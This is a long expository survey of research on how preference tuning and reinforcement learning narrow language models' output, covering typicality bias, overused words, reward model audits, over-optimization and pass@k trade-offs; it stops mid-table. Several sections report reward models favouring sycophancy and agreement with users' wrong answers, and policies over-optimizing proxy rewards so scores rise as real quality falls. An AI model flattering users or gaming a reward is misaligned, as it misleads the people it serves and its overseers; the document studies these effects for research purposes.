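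It usually was. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. In a larger set of 28,283 pairs, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49 after adjusting for correctness.

However, one of two equally correct responses may be clearer or more complete, and a base model may assign higher probability to clear writing. Some of the estimated α could therefore reflect real usefulness.

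The estimate of α also doesn't fit the derivation, because the regression used the average log-probability per token and the derivation uses the total for the whole response. For two responses of 200 tokens each, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to about 0.003 on the total. At β = 0.1, that makes the exponent about 1.03, not 6.7.

Even so, the measured bias could have a large effect. A typicality advantage of one standard deviation multiplied a response's odds of being preferred by about 1.42. At β = 0.1, the RLHF optimum raises this factor to the tenth power, or about 33. The HelpSteer data therefore support a strong pull toward typical text, but they don't show that tuning raises whole-response probabilities to the sixth power.

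The simple exponent also depends on using the same model to measure familiarity and to compute the KL penalty. The estimates of α used base models, but developers usually start reinforcement learning from an SFT model. If annotators favour text to which the base model assigns high probability, the optimum multiplies the SFT model's probability by a power of the base model's. This can still favour conventional text, but it no longer simply sharpens the starting model.

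Zhang and colleagues also tested five base models on four preference datasets: OpenAI TL;DR, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer-v2 and Skywork Preference. The models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. GPT-4 supplied the UltraFeedback labels, so the pattern isn't confined to human annotators. But the comparison did not control for response quality. If base models tend to give better responses higher probability, these rates should exceed 50% even if annotators judged only quality.

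### Predictable stories and the models that judge them

To test the cause directly, researchers could tune two copies of a model on sets of preference data that differ only in typicality. Without such a test, the timing of the change in a model's writing offers a clue.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through SFT and DPO. They had each checkpoint write 200 very short stories and measured how surprising each token was to the other family's base model. Compared with stories from their own family's base model, those from the trained OLMo-2 checkpoints were 7.0 to 9.2% less surprising, and those from the trained Zephyr checkpoints were 24 to 25% less surprising. Almost all of this drop came at SFT, before either family had trained on preference pairs, so typicality bias in those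 pairs can't have caused it.

Preference tuning did seem to have an effect beyond that of SFT. Nik Khah and Bahreini also measured how much more familiar each story was to a family's final model than to its base model. By this measure, DPO stories were more familiar than SFT stories on all ten prompts in both families. The OLMo-2 result is more convincing because neither scoring model had generated the SFT or DPO stories. Zephyr's DPO model is also its final model, so it scored its own stories.

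Developers often use language models to label preference data, which could create a feedback loop in which tuned models write predictable text and then reward other models for doing the same. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this by having every checkpoint choose the better story in 200 pairs from the other model family. Compared with its base model, no trained judge's estimated tendency to pick the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point. The study used only ten prompts, so it can't rule out growth of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

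Training made the judges more sensitive to length and to the order of the stories. It also made their answers to "Which is more creative?" unreliable. When Zephyr's SFT model compared a story with the same words in random order, it picked the scrambled version as more creative 87% of the time.

### Length and formatting

Length is the best-known surface feature in preference data, although studies disagree about how much it matters. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that preferred responses are only slightly longer on average, and that length, sentiment and politeness each have limited influence. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an analysis of large-scale crowdsourced votes in which length was a dominant style factor.

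Both could be right for their own data. Even a slight preference for longer responses can become a strong one at the RLHF optimum.

Some of the preference for longer responses is reasonable, since a request for a detailed explanation deserves a longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two ways to correct for length bias, balancing response lengths in the data and separating length from quality inside the reward model. Both weakened the link between reward and length, but lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

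Formatting can influence rewards in a similar way. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists bold text among the features that reward models may favour regardless of content. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that subtle preferences for features such as bold text and emoji can substantially change model behaviour.

Reward model biases, such as favouring longer responses, mostly make responses to different prompts look alike, so a correlation between reward and length is weak evidence that training makes a model repeat the same ideas.

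### Overused words

Chatbots' fondness for words such as "delve" offers a more specific test. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, first compared the vocabulary of two versions of Llama 3.2-3B, the base model and the tuned Instruct model. Each version continued 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from 2020. Some words became far more common after tuning:

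| Word | Uses per million, base | Uses per million, Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| necessitate | 0.6 | 9.6 |

Of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more often than the base model, 813 were also more common in Instruct's text than in the human-written endings of the same abstracts.

Juzek and Ward then tested whether people like such words. The Instruct model wrote hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts, and the researchers selected 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had many of the overused words and the other had few. They recruited 400 participants, mostly from Africa, because technology companies often hire annotators in the Global South. Excluding careless responses left 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time, a small but statistically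 significant preference.

With β at 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the RLHF optimum turns a 52.4% preference for one of two responses into about a 72% probability of producing it. A preference too weak for annotators to notice could therefore plausibly change a model's vocabulary. This amplification doesn't by itself explain an 85-fold increase in "nuanced", however. Participants chose the version with more overused words only 46.6% of the time when it included "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out too much, but they did not design the experiment to test this.

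They also can't isolate preference tuning as the cause, because the Instruct model went through SFT and safety training as well. They consider learning from human feedback the most plausible explanation, as they did in their 2024 paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, after testing Llama models. The newer experiment shows that people slightly prefer text with these words, but comparing checkpoints before and after preference tuning would give stronger evidence about the cause.

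### Audits of reward models

Researchers can also test reward models directly by changing one feature of a response and seeing how the score changes. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) did this with five reward models, including the leader on a popular benchmark.

One test of length bias used grade-school maths questions, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of about 170 words and a wordier correct answer of about 480. An older reward model did no better than chance at picking the shorter correct answer over the wrong one, but often picked the wordy correct answer. Several newer models had the opposite bias: they were more likely to score a wrong answer above a correct one when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

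All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalized expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The models also rewarded agreement with the user. On questions that a model got right without a hint, a user's incorrect suggestion made it favour the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model.

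The audit's closest finding to typicality bias is that a reward model may favour the writing style of one language model family and penalize another's. Fein and colleagues measured how much more likely each of 4,800 responses was under one language model than under a panel of others, then correlated this with the response's reward. The average correlation was only about 0.1 in either direction, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

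A bias towards common language appears even in one-word answers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, in one word. The models tended to overvalue frequent tokens, though one gave its highest scores to the rare words "felicity" and "sonder" as well as to forms of "love" and "wonder". The ten models' rankings differed greatly, so developers who use different reward models could push their language models toward different words.

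Written principles don't necessarily prevent these biases. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers had AI models label preferences according to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. They then fitted a reward model that scores responses on a list of named behaviours. The weight on sycophancy was positive with labels from Gemma, near zero with labels from Qwen and negative with labels from GPT-OSS. Because the weight was visible, the researchers could change it, and a larger penalty on sycophancy substantially reduced how much users' stated opinions affected the model's feedback.

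That intervention is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation would be, though it concerns flattery rather than variety. Fein and colleagues did not test whether language models pick up the biases they found. Correcting one bias may strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* identifies sycophancy and expressed confidence as the features that correcting for length is most likely to affect.

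### Responses on which people disagree

Most preference datasets have only a few labels per item, too few to distinguish a response that everyone finds mediocre from one that half of people love. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 labels per item for responses to questions from Infinity-Chat, their set of about 26,000 open-ended queries from real chatbot users.

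Annotators rated 15 responses to each of 50 prompts on a five-point scale, giving 18,750 ratings in all. They also made 12,500 comparisons between pairs of responses. They often disagreed about which response in a pair was better, and on some pairs their votes were spread almost evenly across the options.

Jiang and colleagues compared average human ratings of responses with scores from six leading reward models, four AI judges and 56 language models. Each language model's score measured how predictable a response was under that model. All three kinds of score matched human ratings less well when responses were of similar quality or when annotators disagreed.

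Part of this drop is probably statistical. Correlations usually shrink when the items are nearly equal in quality, because there is less real variation to detect. Averages are also less precise when people disagree. The result therefore doesn't prove that reward models are especially weak on disputed responses.

Even when people like two responses equally, a reward model has to give each one a score. If it scores one of two equally popular metaphors 0.3 points higher, that metaphor gets the same advantage in training as the scarecrow pun. Jiang and colleagues make this argument, and their annotation study supports the claim that reward models make such scoring errors. They did not train models on those scores, so the effect on output is untested.

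### Over-optimization

Reward models are most reliable on responses similar to the ones people compared in the training data. As reinforcement learning moves a language model away from those responses, the language model produces more responses that the reward model scores too highly. The score keeps rising while real quality levels off or falls, which researchers call over-optimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the standard of quality. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimized against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses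 and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

In both cases, the gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its data. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls with further optimization. Larger reward models and more data gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did barely better than chance.

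Random error explains part of this. If the proxy score is real quality plus random error, choosing the highest-scoring response partly selects for large positive errors. But Gao and colleagues showed that when quality and error are independent and normally distributed, this selection only slows the improvement in real quality. The later fall in quality needs another explanation, such as errors that get worse on unfamiliar responses.

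Gao and colleagues found that the gold score at any given distance from the starting model was about the same with or without a KL penalty. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping, limiting how far the model moved but providing little other benefit. They cautioned that this could depend on their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found over-optimization in DPO and related methods, which do not train a separate reward model. It fitted the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Smaller models, and models held closer to the reference model, relied more on simple features such as length. Adding a length correction did not solve over-optimization and may have made it worse.

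The possible harm from over-optimizing a reward model depends on how common its very large errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove that if these errors are common enough ("heavy-tailed"), a language model can receive an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model, even with a KL penalty. If they are rare enough, loosening the penalty can keep making the model more useful. The reward models they tested appeared to fall into this second, safer group.

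The newest measurements concern the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much real quality can improve, roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving further from the reference model can't raise this limit. More data raises it, but slowly: in the simplest version of the formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%.

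Aouad and colleagues tested the formula over that range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It explained 95 to 99% of the variation in peak quality. A plain logarithm fit almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact square-root form is less certain than the diminishing returns. They used best-of-n sampling and reweighted sampled responses rather than training a language model against the proxies.

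Over-optimization and narrowing are different problems, though both get worse as a model moves away from its reference. These experiments measured quality, not diversity, and a model can lose most of its variety before its quality peaks. For example, if 1,000 comparisons are relevant to a prompt, the KL budget under the formula would be about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. This is enough to put all the model's probability on a single response that the reference model gave one time in a thousand.

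## How learning from sampled answers reduces the range of solutions

When a checker gives every correct answer the same reward, correct answers keep their original proportions under the optimal-policy formula. Real training often changes those proportions because it uses only a handful of sampled answers at a time, so what the model learns depends on which answers it happens to produce.

### One update with GRPO

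Many developers run RLVR with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. One update goes like this:

1. The model samples a group of answers to a prompt, often 8 or 16.
2. A checker gives each answer its reward, usually 1 or 0.
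3. The algorithm works out each answer's advantage, which measures how far its reward is above or below the group average.
4. The update makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely.

Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Flat-RLVR*, write the advantage of answer i as

A_i = (R_i − R̄) / (σ + ε)

where R_i is its reward, R̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, and a clipping rule limits how far one batch of samples can push a token's probability. The updated model then samples new answers and the process repeats.

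If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update. This happens often on hard problems. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) calculates that a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem gets no correct answer in 66% of groups of eight. With a 1% chance, this rises to 92% of groups, and with a 0.2% chance, to 98%.

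Training can't directly reinforce a correct answer that the model never samples. The answer's probability still changes, though, because the same weights produce every answer. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* gives an approximation for this side effect. An update on answer j changes the log-probability of answer i by about

η · A_j · (U_i · U_j)

where η is the learning rate and U is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make an answer more likely. If two answers need similar changes to the weights, rewarding one also helps the other. Among correct solutions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote for MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this coupling was much stronger between solutions that used the same method. Between different methods it was weak or negative. Rewarding an algebraic solution would therefore tend to help other algebraic solutions, but do little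 for a geometric one that the model didn't sample, or even make it less likely.

### How a small lead grows

Equally good answers can drift apart even when the model samples both of them. Sinha, Elango and Liu explain why in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They simplify the model to a list of possible outcomes, each with its own adjustable score, and follow the exact gradient of the average reward. For two outcomes i and j, they derive

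d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

Here p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage, its reward minus the current average. p appears because the model samples common outcomes more often, so training reinforces them more often.

Suppose a model gives correct answer A 40% of the time, correct answer B 20% of the time and a wrong answer the remaining 40%. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, so the average reward is 0.6 and A and B both have an advantage of 0.4. But A's score rises at a rate of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and B's at only 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. If we follow the equations until wrong answers have fallen to 1%, A has about 88% of the probability and B about 11%. A goes from twice as likely as B to about eight times as likely, even though both get the same reward.

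If A and B start equally likely, the exact gradient keeps them equally likely. But a group of eight sampled answers might by chance contain three copies of A and one of B, which would make A more likely than B in the next round. Sinha and colleagues call the result a "rich-get-richer" loop.

Their claims that the growth is exponential and that collapse is inevitable under any optimization algorithm both look too strong. As wrong answers disappear, the advantage of a correct answer shrinks toward zero, so the gap between A and B widens ever more slowly. Whether collapse occurs also depends on the algorithm. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, analyses natural policy gradient, which rescales each update so that common outcomes get no extra reinforcement. Under that rule, equally successful strategies keep their original ratio.

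The loop appears in small experiments. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded endpoints, where 35 paths led to one and 7 led to the other. A model trained with GRPO reached both early in training, but by the end nearly every sample went to the endpoint with 35 paths. The training included an entropy bonus, which rewards variety in general, but this did not prevent the collapse.

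### Dividing the reward by an answer's frequency

Their correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its share of the group. Suppose a group of eight contains four copies of a correct answer A, one copy of another correct answer B, and three wrong answers. A's share is one half, so each copy earns 2. B's share is one eighth, so it earns 8. The average reward is 2, so A has no advantage and B has a large one. In the idealized model, training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so equally good answers become equally likely.

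Sinha and colleagues tested this on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles that have several valid answers. A model might have to propose causal graphs that fit some observations, for example, or block structures that match a view from above. They trained Gemma-3 4B, a small open model, and measured the share of all valid answers that turned up in its samples:

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
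|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Block structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The result for causal graphs comes from the best of fifteen combinations of group size and limit on extreme weights. With groups of four, recovery was only 17.6%, because small groups give poor estimates of how common an answer is.

The method also requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. This is easy for graphs and Boolean expressions but harder for essays, which can make the same argument in different words. In the grid experiment, the model still settled on a few paths to each endpoint. Similarly, counting final answers would not help preserve different solution methods for a maths problem with one correct number.

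### Measuring solutions with pass@k

Researchers usually use pass@k to measure the range of problems that a reasoning model can solve. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score for a benchmark is the average over its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 20% of the time, and after training it solves the first 90% of the time but never solves the second.

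| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 45.0% |
| 2 | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.95% |
| 4 | 59.0% | 49.995% |
| 8 | 83.2% | 50.0% |

Training more than doubles accuracy on the first attempt, but from four attempts onward the base model is ahead.

Pass@k counts how many problems a model solves, regardless of how many different solutions it finds. A model could lose all but one of its methods for each problem and still have a perfect score. The measure therefore detects narrowing only when the model stops solving a problem.

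### Do base models solve more problems?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the pattern from the example across a wide range of models. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B, with versions trained with RLVR. The trained models scored higher at k = 1 on all six benchmarks, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. Tests on programming and on questions about images gave similar results.

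With enough attempts, a model can guess the correct number without solving the problem. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had answered. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning on 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model on 23 of 25. Guessing doesn't explain the result, at least on those problems. They also found that the base model could already produce the trained models' reasoning with reasonable probability. They concluded that RLVR, as developers then practised it, made existing solutions easier to sample but added no new ones. Training a model on a stronger model's answers, however, could add new solutions.

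*ProRL*, also from 2025, reached the opposite conclusion. According to Liu's summary, the paper argues that prolonged training expands what a model can solve and keeps the trained model ahead at large k.

Part of the dispute is statistical. Estimates of pass@k at neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples, so separate error bars at each point can't show that two curves cross. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) applies a stricter test, using one confidence band for the whole difference between the curves. A crossing counts only if the band shows the trained model ahead at some k and behind at a larger one. Of nine public models, tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, only one passed, and only narrowly. None passed after a correction for multiple tests. The nine included four of the trained models that Yue and colleagues used.

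A tight token limit also makes the base model look worse than it is, because the checker marks unfinished answers wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit on 30.6% of its answers, compared with 12.2% for its trained version, DeepScaleR-1.5B. On the same 1,000 problems, the curves did not cross at 8,000 tokens but clearly did at 32,000.

Yang then tested four models on 1,060 competition problems that were absent from DeepScaleR's training data, with 32,000 tokens and 128 attempts per problem. DeepScaleR-1.5B and ProRL's own 1.5-billion-parameter model both fell behind their shared base model, at some point between about 11 and 63 attempts. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no reliable loss. So prolonged training didn't prevent a crossing on these problems, but neither does every model trained with RLVR have one. (The two larger models might still fall behind with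 more than 128 attempts.)

The effect of training varies widely between problems, which the averages don't show. ProRL's base model solved each of two problems from a 2024 competition in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Yang attributes the whole deficit at large k to such losses, which affected only 2–3% of the problems that the base model had solved. On those problems, the trained models usually finished their reasoning but kept giving the same wrong answer. They still failed most of the problems when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution.

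A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence that the reinforcement learning caused the losses. Yang trained copies of the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with four versions of GRPO and with SFT, then tested them on 3,000 new problems. All four GRPO models fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096, while the SFT model stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

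### Gains and losses within one training run

A falling pass@256 could mean that training adds no new solutions, or that it adds some and loses more. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, distinguished these cases by tracking individual problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data), with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. They then tested it on 976 problems from three other benchmarks, sampling 256 answers to each.

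The base model solved 711 of the 976 problems at least once. After two epochs of training, the model solved 70 of the other 265, but by the end it solved only 38 of them. It also no longer solved 152 of the original 711, a net loss of 114 problems.

A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts can easily fail all of the next 256 without having changed. Yuan and colleagues calculated that an unchanged model would have about a 3% chance of going from zero correct answers to five, or from five to zero. Only 3 of the 38 gains were that large, compared with 32 of the 152 losses. The losses are therefore much better established than the gains, since chance alone might produce a few gains of that size across hundreds of problems.

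They attribute the losses to "overtraining", in which most updates go to problems the model can already solve. If one answer in eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, and at that rate pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. More training can make the model more reliable on that problem, but it can't raise pass@256, and it keeps concentrating probability on the answers the model already favours. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two of the benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

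To test the explanation, Yuan and colleagues restricted updates to problems on which all eight answers were wrong. Standard GRPO would learn nothing from these problems because it subtracts the group's average reward, so they gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 and did not subtract the average. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Restricting updates to problems with more correct answers tended to lower pass@256. Making wrong answers less likely leaves more probability for all other answers, including correct ones that the model has not yet sampled and so can't be rewarded for.

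The experiments used one training set and one run per method. They suggest that some of the usual gain in pass@1 from RLVR comes from the model learning to put its answer where it will be graded. When Yuan and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any marked box, the base model's scores improved on every benchmark.

### Why rare correct answers are the most vulnerable

Zhou looks at which problems the model stops solving after training. An idealized version of the argument assumes that training makes the model always solve a problem if the base model's success rate on it is above some threshold, and never solve it otherwise.

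Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 0.5%, and the threshold lies between these rates. Training raises the success rate on the first problem by 70 percentage points at k = 1 but by almost nothing at k = 256, because the base model almost always solves it within 256 attempts. On the second problem, training lowers the success rate by only half a point at k = 1 but by 72 points at k = 256. A benchmark that contains both kinds of problem can therefore show a large gain in single-attempt accuracy and a loss when many attempts are allowed.

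The problems most at risk are those the base model rarely solves but sometimes solves given many attempts. Zhou defines them as problems with a success rate below 10% but more than a 40% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. Most groups of eight sampled answers to such a problem contain no correct one, so training rarely reinforces correct answers to it directly, while updates on easier problems change the shared weights.

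To test this, Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, three times with different random seeds. A second version of the training, called per-problem base anchoring, kept the model close to the base model on any problem where all eight of the base model's answers were wrong.

| Attempts | Base model | GRPO | GRPO with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 29.0% |
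| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% |
| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% | 67.9% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 73.0% |

GRPO scored only 0.8 points below the base model at 256 attempts. This gap is about as large as the variation between seeds, so it is weak evidence that the base model overtakes GRPO. Anchoring's advantage over plain GRPO is more convincing because it was between 4.6 and 4.8 points in all three runs.

In a separate set of 3,000 problems, pass@256 on the vulnerable group fell by 39 points after GRPO and rose slightly with anchoring. The scale of these losses is uncertain because Zhou reports an average of 654 lost problems in the vulnerable group but 201 across all problems, and does not explain why the group's figure is larger than the total.

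One comparison supports the overtraining account. When Zhou stopped a GRPO run after 300 of 1,000 steps, its pass@1 matched the full run's 25.0%, and its pass@256 was 1.8 points higher.

### When the curves must cross

Liu asks whether any training method could avoid this trade-off, and treats a model as a mixture of solution strategies that it uses across many problems. Each strategy has a fixed chance of solving each problem, and training changes only how often the model picks each one.

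Suppose 60% of problems can be solved only with algebra and 40% only with geometry, and the base model tries algebra 60% of the time and geometry the rest. Its pass@1 is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Training that raises its use of algebra to 90% lifts pass@1 to 58%, but success on the geometry problems falls from 40% to 10%. With two attempts per problem, the base model solves more problems than the trained model, 76% compared with 67%.

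The theorem generalizes the example. If each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. Liu proves that if, in addition, the problems the base model solves least often can be solved only by strategies with below-average success overall, the base model must overtake the trained one at large k. In the example, geometry meets this condition.

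The first condition matters because if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, and better on some, a model can shift toward it without losing anything. Liu also constructs a case with three strategies, each the best at something, where a near-generalist can replace the other two without making any problem harder. So the paper's subtitle, "Every pass@1 Gain Has a pass@k Price", overstates the theorem.

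The analysis also assumes that training adds no new abilities. It treats the list of strategies, and the model's skill at each one, as fixed. The theorem doesn't apply if training teaches a model to make fewer algebra mistakes, or to combine algebra and geometry in a way it never did before. Liu trained no models, and the paper's main real-world example is Zhou's published scores. The paper clearly explains how narrowing could stop a model from solving some problems, but it can't show whether reinforcement learning produces new solutions.

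### When accuracy falls too

In most of these experiments, the trained model remained better on the first attempt. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* reports a more serious failure, in which accuracy itself suddenly drops late in training. This happened in two model families, Qwen and Phi, and with five training methods, two of which penalized moving away from the reference model.

The proposed cause is a more extreme form of the same concentration. As one strategy takes over, the model loses access to the methods that other problems need, and its accuracy eventually falls. The updates from different answers became more closely aligned before accuracy fell, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove that the alignment caused the decline.

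### Small open models and frontier systems

Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and problems with short, checkable answers. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and suggested that larger-scale training and repeated interaction with an environment might produce new reasoning.

Frontier systems have since solved problems far beyond these benchmarks. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns the behaviour of waves and had been open since 1991. Whatever narrowing occurs in training doesn't confine such systems to problems that people have already solved.

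However, the proof doesn't show that reinforcement learning added the ability. Researchers would need to know how often the corresponding base model could find a proof, but a success rate of one in a billion would look like zero in any practical test. The proof also doesn't show that the system kept its full range of methods, because a model can prove a new theorem and still have lost solutions to easier problems.

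## Which training stage removes the most diversity

In 2022, many people who experimented with OpenAI's models blamed RLHF for repetitive output. A post called *Mysteries of mode collapse* collected examples from text-davinci-002, an instruction-following version of GPT-3. Asked "Are bugs real?", the model kept replying that there is no one answer, and it often gave a single next token a probability above 99%. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, whereas the older base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly. When the author edited some answers partway through and let the model continue, it usually returned to almost the same ending.

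The post's original title ended with "due to RLHF", but OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples, which is a form of SFT. By the time the author learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on the model, they had discussed it with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had corrected the mistake.

A follow-up post in 2023 tested text-davinci-003, which did go through RLHF. That model showed no preference for 97, and on another prompt the base model's probabilities were the most concentrated. These tests covered only a few prompts, and one commenter found the RLHF model's poems much more alike than those of text-davinci-002. The same commenter pointed out that single-token probabilities can miss this kind of sameness. For example, a model may have many likely next words at every step and still end every story with a wedding.

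### Measuring diversity

To compare training stages, researchers need measures that cover whole responses. Karouzos and colleagues used four in their study of Olmo 3:

- **Distinct n-grams (EAD).** An n-gram is a run of n tokens. EAD counts the different n-grams in a set of responses and divides by the number that random draws from the vocabulary would produce, so that long responses don't score higher just for being long.
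- **Embedding distance.** A separate neural network turns each response into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The score is the average distance between pairs of responses, from 0 (same meaning) to about 1 (unrelated).
- **Contradiction scores.** A classifier estimates whether one response implies or contradicts another. The score is near 0 when responses imply each other, 1 when they are neutral and above 1 when they mostly contradict each other.
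- **Effective number of responses (the Vendi score).** This converts the similarities among a set of responses into a count of distinct ones.

Suppose 16 samples express three ideas, one of them 10 times, another 4 times and the last one twice. Their shares are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. The entropy of those shares is

−(0.625 ln 0.625 + 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.125 ln 0.125) ≈ 0.90

and e^0.90 is about 2.5. The samples therefore count as about 2.5 ideas, because one idea dominates. Three equally common ideas would count as exactly 3.

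The Vendi score gives the same result if responses that share an idea have a similarity of 1 and all others have a similarity of 0. It also handles partial similarity, because it is computed from the entropy of the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix. For example, two responses with a similarity of 0.5 count as about 1.75 responses.

The measures can move in opposite directions. When Karouzos and colleagues asked models for stories, EAD rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for a fully tuned one, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. They conclude that tuned models use varied wording to express nearly the same content. Part of the rise in EAD could come from the base model repeating itself within a story, which lowers the base model's score.

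All four measures can miss similarities that a reader would notice. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, looked at the emotional arcs and openings of stories. Both became less diverse even with training methods designed to preserve diversity.

### Three training routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters each. They drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, which included summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. All the checkpoints descend from the same base model by one of three routes:

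- **Think** went through SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions by two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, followed by DPO and RLVR.
- **Instruct** started from Think's SFT checkpoint and went through a second round of SFT, on about 2.2 million examples without reasoning. These came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. DPO and RLVR followed.
- **RL-Zero** skipped SFT and DPO. Its six versions applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with different rewards.

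The table shows how much each stage reduced or increased embedding distance, as a percentage of the base model's. "Kept" is the percentage that remained at the end.

| Task | Think: SFT, DPO, RL | Think: kept | Instruct: SFT, DPO, RL | Instruct: kept | RL-Zero: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (XSum) | −80, −6, +6 | 20% | −37, −44, 0 | 18% | 94% |
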